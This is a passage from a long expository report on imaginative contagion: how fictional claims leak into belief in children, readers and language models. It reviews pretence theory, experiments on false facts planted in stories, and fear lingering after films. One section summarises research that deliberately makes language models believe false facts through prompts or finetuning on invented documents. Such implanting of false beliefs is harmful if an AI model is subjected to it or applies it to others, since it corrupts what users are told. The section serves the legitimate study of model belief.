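# Imaginative contagion: how fiction leaks into belief in humans and language models

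## How people imagine things without believing them, and what counts as a leak

Imaginative contagion is a term from the philosophy of mind, coined by Tamar Szabó Gendler, for cases in which imagining something affects a person in ways that ordinarily require believing it. Psychologists study related effects, such as how readers pick up false facts from stories, and AI researchers have begun testing how language models, the programs behind chatbots, come to treat invented claims as true. Usually, though, people can imagine something without changing what they believe, as they do at a pretend tea party.

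In *A Cognitive Theory of Pretense*, Nichols and Stich describe how the psychologist Alan Leslie ran such a party as an experiment. A child "fills" two toy cups with pretend juice or tea from a bottle. The experimenter turns one cup upside down, shakes it and puts it back beside the other. When asked for the empty cup, two-year-olds point to the one that was turned over, even though both cups have been empty the whole time.

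The child and the experimenter both understand that their talk of juice isn't meant to be true of the real world. This shared understanding is the fictional frame, and novels, films and role-play have one too. According to *Pretense and imagination* (Liao and Gendler, 2011), adults rarely tell a child outright that they are only pretending. They signal it with longer looks at the child, exaggerated or oddly timed movements, and sound effects. At 15 months, children show little sign of believing that a prop really has its pretend properties. By 18 months they can tell pretend actions from genuine ones by behaviour alone, and by three they can explain that you can pet a real dog but not a pretend one.

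A child who spills pretend tea does not expect to find the table wet. Gendler (2003), in *On the relation between pretense and belief*, calls this quarantining. This report uses the term broadly, to mean keeping imagined content from affecting belief, feeling and action as believed content does. Adults do this too. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagination* (2011), a person who daydreams about winning the lottery does not expect to find a million dollars at the cash machine. Yet the child does expect the table to become wet *in the game*, because real tea wets real tables. Gendler calls this mirroring. Pretence is puzzling because the child reasons about the pretend tea much as she would about real tea, but applies the conclusions only within the game.

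### Two stores and one reasoning system

In 2000, the philosophers Nichols and Stich published an influential explanation of how people imagine things without believing them. They draw the mind as boxes joined by arrows. Each box stands for a class of mental states that behave alike, though those states need not be in one part of the brain. Nichols and Stich add a Possible World Box to the familiar Belief Box and Desire Box. The new box is a workspace where the mind describes how things would be under an assumption that the person may neither believe nor want to be true.

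An episode of pretence begins when a premise, such as "we are going to have a tea party", enters the workspace. Very little follows from the premise alone, so the mind also brings in what the person already believes about cups, liquids and parties. Some of those beliefs contradict the premise, since the child knows that there is no juice. Nichols and Stich argue that the conflicts are resolved by the same mechanism that revises people's beliefs when they hear news. Stich once walked into his doctor's office, heard that President Kennedy had been killed, and had to change many beliefs at once. In pretence, this mechanism, which they call the UpDater, handles the premise as if it were news and removes or alters the imported beliefs that clash with it.

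The same inference system that draws conclusions from real beliefs then draws them from what remains. When the experimenter overturns a cup, the child concludes that this cup is now empty and the other is still full. But inference cannot supply everything. One of the students whom Nichols and Stich asked to act out a restaurant scene announced that she was allergic to pepper, which was neither true nor implied by anything in the scene. Nichols and Stich attribute such additions to another component, the Script Elaborator, and say they have no detailed account of how it works.

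None of this yet makes anyone act. On their account, the pretender also forms a true conditional belief, roughly "if this were a tea party, such-and-such would happen", and has a real desire to behave somewhat as people would in that case. The pretender doesn't want to copy the real behaviour completely. For example, one student who was pretending to hear a burglar dialled the emergency number but took care that the call would not go through.

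This account explains quarantine. The child does not come to believe that the cup held juice, because no representation with that content ever entered her Belief Box. She does form accurate beliefs about the game, such as that they *pretended* the cup was full. Nichols and Stich cite an experiment in which Gopnik and Slaughter found that three- and four-year-olds remembered their past pretences without error, while most of the three-year-olds could not report their own earlier false beliefs.

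In this model, quarantine might fail in at least two places. First, Nichols and Stich suggest that pretence and belief use the same "code", so any system that can process one can process the other, and they suspect that the emotions are such a system. If so, a premise can frighten people without becoming a belief. Second, someone might remember the part of the conditional that says "such-and-such would happen" but forget the "if", and so acquire an ordinary false belief.

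Nichols and Stich offer only slight evidence of their own that people keep what they imagine quarantined from what they believe. Ten college students acted out scenes on video, and when the researchers asked afterwards whether it had ever seemed that they were really in a restaurant, everyone said no. Nichols and Stich present this as a collection of examples and make no statistical claim. The answers rule out gross confusion, but they could not reveal a small change in how plausible some incidental claim now seems, and most reported leaks in human belief are changes of this kind.

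Not everyone accepts the separate store. In *Imagination and Belief*, Sinhababu describes an objection from the philosopher Peter Langland-Hassan. On Langland-Hassan's view, a person playing tea party with teddy bears needs only the belief that the rules of the game require acting as if the bears like tea, and the desire to follow the rules. Neither contradicts the belief that the bears are stuffed toys, so nothing needs to be quarantined. Sinhababu thinks this works for games but not for daydreams and novels, which involve little behaviour and much vivid experience. Langland-Hassan later extended the view to fiction, arguing that to imagine that a senator is president when reading a novel is to judge that he is president *according to the novel*. Chasid (2025) knows of nobody else who has defended such a reduction in print.

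Susanna Schellenberg offers a different alternative to separate boxes for imagination and belief. She argues that an actor deep in a role partly loses awareness that he is imagining, and that his state of mind then lies somewhere between imagination and belief. According to the summary in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's 2026 revision, Shen-yi Liao and Tyler Doggett reply that borderline cases are a poor reason to merge two otherwise useful categories.

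This dispute matters less for the study of leaks than one might expect, because all three views give the same observable result: a person treats something that was true only in a story as true of the world. On the two-store view, a false belief from fiction is content that has ended up in the wrong store. For Langland-Hassan, it is a judgement that has lost the words "according to the novel". For Schellenberg, it means that a person has moved along the scale toward belief and not come all the way back.

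### Contagion, and when it happens

In *Imaginative contagion*, Gendler (2006) uses the term for cases in which merely imagining or pretending that P has "effects that we would expect only perceiving or ...". Her examples come from visual imagery, imagined movement, emotional responses to fiction, and social priming, in which thinking about a kind of person influences later behaviour. The definition is deliberately broad and does not require anyone to end up believing P. It covers someone who imagines a tiger in the kitchen and then hesitates at the door, as well as someone who has been imagining sheep and mistakes a distant rock for a ram. Gendler later attributed many such reactions to what she called alief, an automatic response that can conflict with a person's beliefs.

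Blaauw (2006), replying to Gendler in *Belief and pretense*, describes contagion as imagining with "doxastic or doxastic-like consequences", meaning consequences that are beliefs or resemble them. This description covers effects as different as hesitating at a door and asserting a falsehood in an examination, and evidence for the first is not evidence for the second.

A leak is a single failure of quarantine, and it can occur during the pretence or persist after it ends. In a transcript that Nichols and Stich reproduce, a four-year-old called Abe refuses to pretend that a monster is coming, "cause it's too scary". He expects the game to frighten him while he plays it, but he shows no sign of thinking that a real monster is coming. A reader, by contrast, might enjoy a thriller calmly and a month later tell a friend, as a fact, something about poisons that one of its characters made up. She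 makes this mistake because she remembers the claim but has forgotten where she read it. The boy's fear has to be explained by systems that respond to whatever the mind currently represents, and the reader's mistake by memory. A person may be prone to one kind of leak without the other, so researchers have to report when they took their measurements.

People also bring real knowledge into pretence. This is not a failure, because pretence would be impossible without it. A student playing a cashier in the fast-food scene charged $4.85 and used real arithmetic to give $15.15 in play money as change from a twenty. After another server announced that the restaurant was a Wendy's, customers could order hamburgers and fries but not egg rolls. Readers also use real knowledge when they assume that a detective in a novel has lungs.

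Accurate knowledge of a story is not a leak either. Someone who believes that Hamlet is Prince of Denmark *in the play* is right. It is harder to classify a reader who learns something true about the real Venice from a novel set there. Liao and Gendler report that philosophers dispute whether fiction can yield knowledge at all, and some of the beliefs people take from fiction are clearly welcome. Experimenters can avoid the question by planting false claims in the story.

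### A simple measure

Suppose that a story contains a false claim. The size of the leak is then:

*leak = acceptance rate among people exposed to the fiction − acceptance rate among people not exposed to it*

Both rates must come from a question asked outside the frame, about the real world.

In an invented example, 400 people take part in an experiment. Half, chosen at random, read a short story in which a vet says that goldfish close their eyes to sleep, which is false because goldfish have no eyelids. The other half read a story of the same length without the remark. A day later, everyone takes a general-knowledge quiz that doesn't mention either story but asks whether goldfish close their eyes to sleep. Sixty-eight of the 200 people who read the claim say yes (34 per cent), compared with 44 of the 200 who didn't (22 per cent). The leak is the difference, 12 percentage points. With groups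 of this size, chance alone could move that figure by almost nine points either way, so an experimenter would report a range of about 3 to 21 points.

Without the comparison group, the leak would look nearly three times as large. A third of the readers hold the false belief, but most of them would have held it anyway, because the claim sounds reasonable and few people have thought about fish eyelids. If 34 per cent of the comparison group had also said yes, the leak would be zero, even with the same answers from the readers.

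If the quiz instead asks whether goldfish close their eyes *in the story*, perhaps 180 of the 200 readers say yes. That 90 per cent measures attention and memory, since a reader who gives this answer has kept the story separate from the real world. A vague question is worse, because some people will answer about the story and others about the world, and the experimenter cannot tell which. The quiz has to make clear that it is about real goldfish, preferably without reminding people of the vet.

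The figure is a net effect, so twelve points could mean that the story persuaded 24 people, or that it persuaded 30 and made 6 others doubt a claim they would otherwise have accepted. It also applies only to claims. The same subtraction works for feelings and habits if acceptance is replaced with another outcome, such as how long people take to open a door.

### Language models

A language model is a program that reads text and gives every possible next word a probability (strictly, every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word). To write, it picks a likely word, adds it to the text, and repeats. After "Is Hogwarts real or fictional? It is", a model will give some probability to "real" and some to "fictional", and researchers can see both probabilities.

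Those probabilities depend on the model's weights and its context. The weights are a very large set of numbers that training adjusts gradually until the model's predictions fit an enormous body of text. The context is the text the model is currently processing, including any instructions from the developer, the conversation so far, and any documents the user has pasted in. The context lasts for one conversation, while the weights stay the same across conversations unless somebody trains the model further. Further training on a smaller, more specific body of text is called finetuning.

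Developers use finetuning and other methods to make a raw text predictor answer as a helpful assistant. The character a model speaks as is its persona. The default persona is the Assistant, and a user can ask for others, such as a ship's captain or a suspicious innkeeper.

People dispute what it would mean for a language model to believe something, but experiments can use a functional definition, in which a model believes a claim if it treats the claim as true in its answers, inferences and internal states. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make models believe false claims, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual figure is 350°F. They then looked for three signs of belief. The model should use the claim where nobody has mentioned it, for example when writing code for a smart oven. It should hold to the claim when a critic argues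 against it. And the pattern of activity inside the model should resemble the pattern that true statements produce. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) uses a simpler definition, in which a model believes a fact if it behaves as if it does.

The same measure of a leak works for language models, and the comparison is easier to make. Psychologists must compare people who read a story with other people who didn't, because the same person can't do both. Researchers can run the same model with and without the story in its context, or compare a finetuned model with a copy saved before finetuning.

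False claims about events after a model's training data ended still need a comparison with the untouched model, because it may already agree with them. In the experiments of Slocum and colleagues, it agreed with many. The researchers had started from surprising true events, such as the fall of the Assad regime, and the false version said that the event had not happened, which was the better guess for a model with no later news. On open-ended questions about these events, the untouched model declined to answer about half the time and the finetuned model about a fifth of the time, and the reported rates count only the answers given. Subtracting one rate from the other therefore compares different sets of answers, so refusals need to be counted separately.

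The requirement to ask outside the frame has a counterpart in tests of language models. Sutradhar and Roger placed false facts in a labelled slot in the prompt, the text that a model reads before it answers. When their unmodified model went along with such a fact, it almost always named the source, with a phrase like "the provided facts say". They did not count those answers as belief. This was right because the model used the claim while still attributing it to its source, as a reader does by answering "yes, in the story", which is not a leak either.

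One way a model can encounter fiction is during training, in which case any effect lies in the weights. Novels, fan encyclopedias and invented languages are all over the internet. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) takes test statements from such sources, including lists of fictional medicines and the vocabularies of Dothraki and Na'vi. It treats these separately from statements invented for the study, because many of the fictional entities have probably appeared in training text.

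A model may also encounter fiction in its current conversation, when a user starts a role-play or pastes in a chapter. The effect then comes from the context, and it is often what the user wants. *Learning to Learn from Context (2026)* examines a benchmark of 1,899 tasks that a model must solve from a supplied text. By the paper's rough count, 56 per cent of the tasks rest on fictional material. The starting model got 17.5 per cent of these right, and extra training on altered public documents raised this to 31.1 per cent. The model got better at reasoning inside a frame, but this result alone doesn't show whether fiction leaks into its beliefs, because the comparison included no questions about the real world.

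Prompting and finetuning can give opposite results for the same claim. Slocum and colleagues found that a persuasive prompt and finetuning on invented documents could each get a model to use a false claim in practical tasks. When a second model argued against the claim over several turns, the prompted models often gave it up, but the finetuned ones mostly did not. Clearing the conversation also removes the prompt, whereas a finetuned claim stays in the weights for later conversations.

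## How false facts from stories enter human belief

People remember a story's plot and characters, along with incidental information, some of which is wrong. In *Can confidence help account for and redress the effects of reading inaccurate information?*, Salovich, Donovan and colleagues (2020) point out that the films *Changeling* and *Bridesmaids* both repeat the myth that people must wait 24 hours before reporting someone missing. In fact, the first 24 hours are often the most important for finding the person. Viewers can pick up the myth even when they know that *Bridesmaids* is a comedy with a made-up plot.

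Psychologists study such errors by planting false claims in stories. A character might mention that Wilmington is the capital of Delaware, when the capital is Dover. A reader who answers "Wilmington" in a later quiz must have read the remark without rejecting it, remembered it, and either forgotten that it came from a story or used it anyway. Experimenters have tried to help readers avoid the error at most of these points.

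### What readers take from a planted claim

Much of this research uses "The Kidnapping", a story that participants read in *The Representation of Fictional Information* (Gerrig and Prentice, 1991). A radical political group takes a student called Brad prisoner, and at the end we learn that his parents and friends staged the kidnapping with the help of an actor. Along the way, the characters discuss real-world topics, such as whether mental illness is contagious and whether brushing your teeth is good for your gums, and half of the claims they make about these topics are false.

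After reading, participants judged whether statements on these topics were true of the real world. They took longer when a character had asserted the false version. A slow answer is weaker evidence of belief than a wrong one, since it shows only that the story interfered with the judgment. In a second experiment, Gerrig and Prentice found signs that readers kept the story's information partly separate from the rest of their knowledge. They concluded that the memory is a hybrid, which is hard to reconcile with Nichols and Stich's model, which has a separate box for each kind of mental state.

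Later experiments, reviewed in Appel and Richter's *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time* (2007), measured how strongly readers agreed with the claims. Prentice, Gerrig and Bailis (1997) found that readers moved toward the false claims, but only when the story took place at a university other than their own. A familiar setting seemed to make people read more critically. But when Wheeler, Green and Brock (1999) repeated the experiment three times, readers moved toward the false claims wherever the story was set.

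In a much more recent study, Salovich and colleagues used the same story and measured the size of the leak directly. Twenty-eight undergraduates read the 19-page text, which contained eight accurate and eight inaccurate claims. They spent seven and a half minutes on unrelated puzzles and then judged 32 statements true or false, having been told to answer about the real world. They got 11 per cent wrong on topics where the story had been accurate and 24 per cent wrong on topics where it had been inaccurate. Another 28 students, who read a mystery story containing none of the claims, got 12 per cent wrong.

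The leak was therefore 12 percentage points. More than 90 per cent of students from the same population had known the correct answers in an earlier test, so the topics were not obscure. The groups were small, and the effect looked weaker when Salovich and colleagues ran a larger version online, in which 71 students got 17 per cent of answers wrong after false claims and 10 per cent wrong after true ones.

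A true-or-false test might exaggerate the problem, because people can say "true" to a statement just because it sounds familiar. Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003), in *Learning Facts From Fiction*, used a harder test that required readers to come up with the answers themselves. In three experiments, people read short stories and took a general-knowledge quiz after a short delay. In experiments of this kind, one reader might read about a character who wants to cross "the Atlantic, the world's largest ocean", another reads the same sentence with the Pacific, and a third reads only of "the world's largest ocean". Correct facts in the stories helped readers answer the quiz, and readers gave a particular wrong answer more often when a story had supplied it.

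### Why readers let false claims past

One explanation is that people can't help believing what they read, at least for a moment. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert argued that people accept a claim as part of understanding it, and that rejecting it is a separate step that takes effort. In *Unbelieving the Unbelievable* (1990), Gilbert, Krull and Malone had people read invented definitions, such as "a monishna is a star", and told them straight afterwards whether each was true or false. On some trials, a tone interrupted them and they had to press a button. The interruption made people more likely to remember false definitions as true, but not true definitions as false. Gilbert took this to mean that people treat a claim as true by default, and that the interruption had stopped them from correcting the false ones.

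Later experiments suggest that people automatically accept only some of the claims they understand. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) noticed that learning that a monishna is *not* a star tells you very little, so people have little reason to store the fact. When the researchers used statements that were informative even if false, interrupting people no longer damaged their memory of which ones were false. Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2009) found that people could reject a false claim while distracted if they already had firm knowledge against it.

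Even a weaker version of Gilbert's account, in which readers accept errors because they lack the time or attention to reject them, predicts that they will accept fewer when reading is easier or slower. Marsh and Fazio (2006), in *Learning errors from fiction*, tested this with stories written at either a sixth-grade or a twelfth-grade reading level. Readers of the easier stories were no less likely to repeat the errors. When Fazio and Marsh (2008) slowed down the presentation of the stories, people made more errors. Readers seem to have the capacity to check for errors but not to use it.

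In *Psychological Processes Underlying Literary Impact*, Gerrig and Rapp (2004) argue that readers must willingly *construct* disbelief, because rejecting information from a story takes deliberate effort. This reverses Coleridge's idea that readers of poetry willingly suspend their disbelief. On this view, a leak needs no special mechanism for belief, and happens when someone reads for pleasure without making the effort to reject what the story says.

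Absorption might be one reason why readers accept false facts from stories. Green and Brock use the word "transportation" for a state in which a reader's attention, feelings and mental imagery are all focused on the story. They propose that parts of the real world then become harder to access. A transported reader may not notice somebody entering the room, and may not think of a fact that contradicts what a character has just said. If this is right, a story should most change the beliefs of the people most absorbed in it.

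The prediction holds up fairly well. Tukachinsky and Tokunaga (2013) pooled the available studies and found a correlation of 0.32 between transportation and outcomes such as beliefs and attitudes. But researchers usually measure absorption by asking readers about it after the story, and readers who already find a story's claims plausible may become absorbed more easily. A reader also probably doesn't need to be absorbed in a book to be influenced by a passing remark about the largest ocean. Absorption better explains changes of opinion on matters the story dwells on than it explains errors of geography.

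Enjoying effortful thinking gives readers little protection against false facts in stories. Appel and Richter measured this trait, which psychologists call need for cognition. Readers who scored high agreed more strongly with the true claims they had read in the story, but their scores made no detectable difference on topics where the story had misled them.

### Whether warnings help

Marsh and Fazio's first experiment tested whether students would rely less on stories if they were warned that the stories contained errors. The warning made no difference. In the last experiment, readers had to look for an error after every sentence, and they later repeated fewer of the errors, but still some. Dreyer (2013), in a summary of the study, adds that readers repeated 5 per cent of the errors they had noticed.

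Some people would have given those wrong answers without reading anything, so the true rate for noticed errors is probably below 5 per cent. Readers who catch a false claim therefore nearly always avoid believing it. Most of the false beliefs people take from stories come from claims they never checked.

In *Ironic effects of drawing attention to story errors*, Eslick, Fazio and Marsh (2011) highlighted the information that readers were supposed to evaluate, and readers became more likely to repeat the highlighted errors. The researchers conclude that readers repeat errors because they don't check the statements, not because they can't tell which ones need checking. Highlighting a claim presumably makes it easier to remember whether or not the reader evaluates it, so readers who don't check a highlighted error are more likely to repeat it later.

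Warnings work a little better outside fiction. In *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation*, Ecker and colleagues (2010) studied people who are told something and later learn that it was wrong. Such people often keep using the information in their reasoning even when they remember the correction well. A detailed warning about this tendency reduced it, while a general reminder that the media don't always check their facts did less. Unlike these people, a reader of "The Kidnapping" gets no correction and has to supply one from what she knows about mental illness.

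In one experiment, Strange and Leung (1999) found that a story was equally persuasive whether they presented it as fiction or as news. An analysis in *Memory of Fictional Information* (Gander, Szita and colleagues, 2023) helps explain this. Novels mix real and invented information. A novel may put an invented character in a real city under a real president, and have him react as real people would. Readers can't tell from the label "fiction" which pieces of information are invented, and if they rejected everything in the novel, they would reject true information too.

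### Remembering the claim and forgetting the story

A reader who didn't question the remark about Wilmington could still get the quiz question right if she remembered that the remark came from a story and distrusted it for that reason. Psychologists call memory of where information came from source memory. If it fades faster than memory of the information itself, a claim that the reader once identified as "something a character said" will eventually seem like something she knows.

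In experiments by Marsh and colleagues, readers could usually say soon after reading that a piece of information had been in the story, but they were less accurate a week later. In a later paper, also called *Learning facts from fiction*, Marsh, Balota and Roediger gave stories to healthy younger and older adults and to people with very mild or mild dementia. Reading relatively well-known facts in a story helped every group answer questions about them later. Alzheimer's disease damages memory for particular episodes early on, so it seems that people can benefit from a story's content even when they remember little of reading it.

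Forgetting the source can't fully explain why readers believe false facts from stories, because the effect appears within minutes of reading, when most people still know where the claim came from. Salovich and colleagues cite experiments by Rapp, Hinze, Slaten and Horton (2014) in which people relied on false information even when they correctly identified it as coming from an obviously fictional story. Readers in several studies also said they had known the false "fact" before reading it, which is very unlikely for a planted error. A reader who believes this can remember that the claim was in the story and still see no reason to distrust it.

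Gander and colleagues argue that source memory alone can't explain how people separate fact from fiction. Most people know that unicorns are fictional, though few could say where they first came across one. They may work it out from what they know about animals, or they may simply associate unicorns with the idea of fiction. Gander and colleagues count both as mechanisms separate from source memory. They also review experiments in which people recalled real and fictional events, and the two kinds of memory were similar in clarity and visual detail. People therefore can't reliably tell from how a memory feels that it comes from fiction.

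The other two mechanisms do little to protect a reader from the remark about Wilmington. Wilmington is a real city in Delaware, so the remark seems plausible when she reasons about it, and nothing about it suggests fiction. She can only rely on remembering where she read it, because she saw the fiction label once, on the cover, and the remark itself carried no label. Researchers who train a language model, by contrast, can attach a source to every document.

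### Whether the effect grows with time

If people gradually forget that a claim came from fiction, they should believe it more as time passes. Psychologists call this a sleeper effect. It can occur when a message comes with a reason to discount it, such as an unreliable source, and people forget the reason before they forget the message. The standard theories of persuasion predict instead that belief in a story's claims will fade, because a message has a lasting effect only on people who thought carefully about its arguments, and people reading a novel rarely do.

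Appel and Richter tested these predictions against each other. They translated "The Kidnapping" into German, moved it to Heidelberg and added a love story to make it more like literature. Of 81 participants, 58 read one of two versions and 23 read an extract from an unrelated novel. Each version contained eight true and eight false claims, and what was true in one was false in the other. Participants rated their agreement with the claims on a nine-point scale. Half did so straight after reading and half about two weeks later, and nobody dropped out.

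A negative score means that readers believed the truth less strongly than the comparison group did. On topics where the story had been false, readers scored −0.34 immediately and −0.61 after two weeks. On topics where it had been true, they scored 0.00 and 0.15, neither of which differs reliably from zero. The gap between true and false topics more than doubled, from 0.34 to 0.76 points, a statistically significant change. Appel and Richter describe this increase as a marked sleeper effect.

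The evidence for growth is weaker than that description suggests. Part of the widening comes from the true topics. On the false topics alone, the average scores of two separate groups of about 29 people differed by 0.27 points, and each average had a standard error of 0.13. By a rough calculation, chance would produce a difference that large about one time in seven. The experiment does show that the effect was still there after two weeks, which is already a problem for theories that expect it to fade.

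The same caution applies to a second finding, that people become surer of their altered beliefs over time. Right after reading, participants were less certain about topics the story had misrepresented than about topics it had described accurately. Two weeks later this difference had almost disappeared. Appel and Richter infer that readers had absorbed the false claims into their general knowledge. However, the change in certainty did not differ significantly between the two kinds of topic (p = 0.32).

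They acknowledge that they also did not measure whether anyone had forgotten the source, and they suggest reminding people of the story just before they answer. A reminder should undo the growth if forgetting the source causes it, but should change nothing if readers never took the story being fiction as a reason for doubt.

The explanations therefore apply to different stages. Failure to check explains the errors people make within minutes of reading, and absorption may cause some of that failure. Fading source memory could explain why the effect lasts and perhaps why it grows, but it explains little about the first ten minutes.

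### What readers could still do when they answer

Readers have a last chance to reject a false claim when they are asked about it. Salovich and colleagues tested whether people sense at that point that their answer may be wrong. After each true-or-false judgement, participants rated their confidence from 1 (a random guess) to 5 (sure of the answer). When the story had been accurate, their confidence averaged 4.48 for correct answers and 3.44 for errors, so it was a useful guide to whether they were right. False claims in the story lowered confidence in correct answers to 4.14 and raised confidence in errors to 3.72.

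To test whether people doubted their wrong answers, the researchers gave another 28 students a third option, "unsure". If the students had chosen it whenever they doubted an answer, most of the errors from the story should have disappeared. They chose it for only 7 per cent of statements. They chose it more often after false claims (11 per cent) than after true ones (3 per cent), but they still gave wrong answers to 19 per cent of statements on topics where the story had misled them, compared with 4 per cent where it had been accurate.

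A wrong answer in a quiz doesn't always reflect a settled belief. Some participants had probably come to think that toothbrushing causes gum disease. Others may have known that it doesn't, but briefly doubted it because of what they had just read and chose the wrong answer. A true-or-false question can't distinguish these two groups, but the confidence ratings suggest that there were participants in both.

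### Imagining events in one's own past

People can also acquire false beliefs from things they imagine for themselves. In *Imagination Inflation*, Garry, Manning and colleagues (1996) asked people how likely it was that various events had happened to them in childhood. Two weeks later, participants briefly imagined some of these events, such as tripping and breaking a window with one hand, and then rated all of them again. Among people who had at first thought the window accident unlikely, 24 per cent of those who imagined it became more confident that it had happened, compared with 12 per cent of those who did not.

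Pezdek and Eddy (2001) objected that this might be a statistical artefact called regression toward the mean. Ratings contain random error, and many of the lowest ones are too low by chance. If the people who gave them rate the event again, their answers will tend to rise toward the average whether or not they have imagined anything. This is a fair explanation of why 12 per cent of the people who imagined nothing became more confident.

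Regression toward the mean is a poorer explanation of the difference between the groups. Garry, Sharman and colleagues (2001) replied that regression should raise the ratings of imagined and unimagined events alike if both started at similar levels, so it can't explain why the imagined ones rose more. Another difficulty is that nobody knows what happened in the participants' childhoods. Some may have broken a window, and imagining it may have brought back a real memory.

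Goff and Roediger (1998) avoided that difficulty by staging the events that participants would later try to remember. Participants performed some simple actions, imagined others and only heard about the rest. In a later session, they imagined actions several times. Two weeks after that, the more often participants had imagined an action they had not performed, the more likely they were to say they had performed it. The experimenters had watched the first session, so they knew these reports were false. Source memory is a good explanation here because participants had to tell a memory of doing something from a memory of imagining it, and each repetition made the imagined action more familiar.

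### How much leaks, and when it is reasonable to learn from fiction

The effects are modest. Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives on beliefs, attitudes, intentions, and behaviors*, combined 37 studies with 7,376 participants and found a correlation of 0.17 between exposure to a narrative and beliefs that agree with it. The correlation for attitudes was 0.19. With two groups of equal size, a correlation of 0.17 means that people exposed to the narrative are, on average, about a third of a standard deviation closer to its position than people who weren't. The analysis covers narratives in general, including messages designed to persuade, so it doesn't directly estimate how often readers absorb a false fact from a novel. In Appel and Richter's experiment, the average shift over both testing times was half a point on a nine-point scale.

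In nearly all these experiments, the claims that leak into belief are incidental remarks about the real world, which characters in a realistic setting offer as ordinary knowledge. Readers of "The Kidnapping" do not come to believe that Brad exists. Rapp and his co-workers found that readers relied less on false claims when the story took place in a fantastic setting. Liao and Gendler report that between the ages of three and five, children start to judge events in realistic stories more likely to happen than events in fantasies. Readers seem to judge how much a story's world resembles their own and to borrow from it accordingly.

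Believing the background facts in a story is often sensible. Novelists who set a book in a real place usually get the geography right, and a reader who had never heard of the Pacific would do well to believe a fictional sea captain who calls it the largest ocean. Suppose a historical novel contains 100 background claims that are new to its reader, and 95 are correct. If she believes them all, she gains 95 true beliefs and 5 false ones. Checking each claim would spoil the book and prevent only 5 errors. Producers of educational soap operas on radio and television count on audiences learning in this way, and have used them to promote literacy and change attitudes related to HIV.

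Half of the claims in the experimental stories are false, and few published novels are that unreliable. Such experiments show how much a habit of trust misleads readers when a story is unreliable, but they provide little evidence of how many false beliefs people pick up from ordinary reading.

This defence works for facts that are new to the reader, but it doesn't explain why someone who already knows that toothbrushing is good for the gums should change her answer because a character in a thriller said otherwise. Most of the students who read "The Kidnapping" would have known the correct answers beforehand, and they still made twice as many mistakes on the topics where the story had misled them.

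## How feelings, habits and self-image carry over from imagined situations

A story can affect how people feel and act without changing any of their beliefs. Someone who has just watched a horror film may check behind the shower curtain even though she is confident that nobody is there. A true-or-false quiz wouldn't detect this effect, because she would get every question right, so researchers have to look at what people feel, what they avoid and how they describe themselves.

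### The paradox of fiction

Philosophers came to this subject through a puzzle about what people feel during the story. In 1975, Colin Radford asked how we can be moved by the fate of Anna Karenina when we know that she never existed. People have emotions about characters they know to be invented, yet it seems that they can only have emotions about things they believe exist. Philosophers call this conflict the paradox of fiction. Radford concluded that our emotions about fiction are irrational.

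Kendall Walton replied in 1978 with the case of Charles, who is watching a horror film in which a green slime comes straight at the audience. Charles shrieks and clutches his chair, although he knows he is in no danger. Walton denies that Charles is literally afraid of the slime. On his view, Charles is playing a game of make-believe with the film as a prop, and the slime frightens him only within the game. Charles's bodily reaction is real, but Walton calls his state "quasi-fear".

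Most philosophers now reject a different part of the puzzle, the claim that emotion requires belief. People grieve over things that might happen but never do, and someone with a phobia can fear a spider she knows is harmless. If emotion doesn't require belief, Charles can really be afraid without believing he is in danger.

In *Explaining Imagination*, Langland-Hassan (2020) explains most of these emotions with ordinary beliefs and desires about the story. He imagines watching a film in which terrorists have seized Buckingham Palace. If he were anxious because he wanted the real palace to be safe, he could calm himself by turning on the news. The news doesn't help, because he wants the palace to be safe *in the film* and believes it isn't. His anxiety ends as soon as he judges that the hero has driven the terrorists out.

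This is a good account of suspense, but it makes lingering fear harder to understand. Once the film is over, the viewer knows how it ended and has nothing left to hope for in the story. Walton's game of make-believe has presumably ended too. Langland-Hassan allows that some emotions are reflexes that need no belief or desire, such as fright when the wind slams a door. A reflex could explain why Charles shrieks, but not why he might still be uneasy long after the film ends.

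### When the fear outlasts the film

In *Infectious Imagination*, the philosopher Alex Fisher distinguishes two ways a feeling can outlast its cause. In immediate contagion, the feeling continues, as when a viewer leaves a horror film jumpy. In delayed contagion, it goes away and comes back, perhaps days later. Immediate contagion is fairly easy to explain, because a racing heart takes time to slow down, whatever made it race. Delayed contagion requires the person to have learned or remembered something.

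Most of the evidence on delayed fright comes from asking people about their past. Harrison and Cantor (1999) surveyed about 150 American students, and 90 per cent described a film or programme that had frightened them in childhood or adolescence and continued to affect them afterwards. About a quarter said they still felt some of the fear. In a later collection of student accounts, Cantor found that *Jaws* had made some people nervous about swimming in lakes and pools as well as in the sea.

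These numbers are hard to interpret because the students were remembering events from years before, and there was no comparison group who had never seen the films. A child who was already anxious may have been both more easily frightened by a film and more likely to be anxious as an adult. Someone who avoids the sea after *Jaws* may falsely believe that shark attacks are more common than they are. But a learned association between open water and fear better explains the fear of swimming pools, since nobody thinks there are sharks in a pool and the film doesn't suggest it.

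In a controlled experiment, Cantor and Omdahl (1991) showed some children a dramatised scene of a fatal house fire and others a scene of a drowning, so each group served as a comparison for the other. Afterwards the children worried more about the kind of accident they had watched and were less keen on activities connected with it. The experimenters measured this soon after the scene, so the result supports immediate contagion. It doesn't separate feeling from belief, because fires and drownings do happen, and a child who worries more about them might have come to think them more likely.

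### The imagined creature and the poison label

Experiments in which people know the danger is unreal separate fear from belief more clearly. Harris and colleagues (1991) showed four- and six-year-olds two empty boxes and asked them to imagine a creature inside one. Some imagined a friendly animal and others a monster. The children said that the creature was only pretend. When the experimenter made an excuse to leave the room, some of the younger children who had imagined a monster did not want to be left alone. Children who stayed paid more attention to the box with the imagined creature, and many touched or opened it.

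Harris and his colleagues suggested that imagining the creature had made the children wonder whether it might really be there. The second box helps to rule out boredom, since a bored child would have explored both. But the experimenter had talked about only one of the boxes, which would make that box more interesting to any child. A child who expected to find a monster in the box would also be unlikely to open it. The children who didn't want to be left alone are better evidence of fear, but there were only a few of them.

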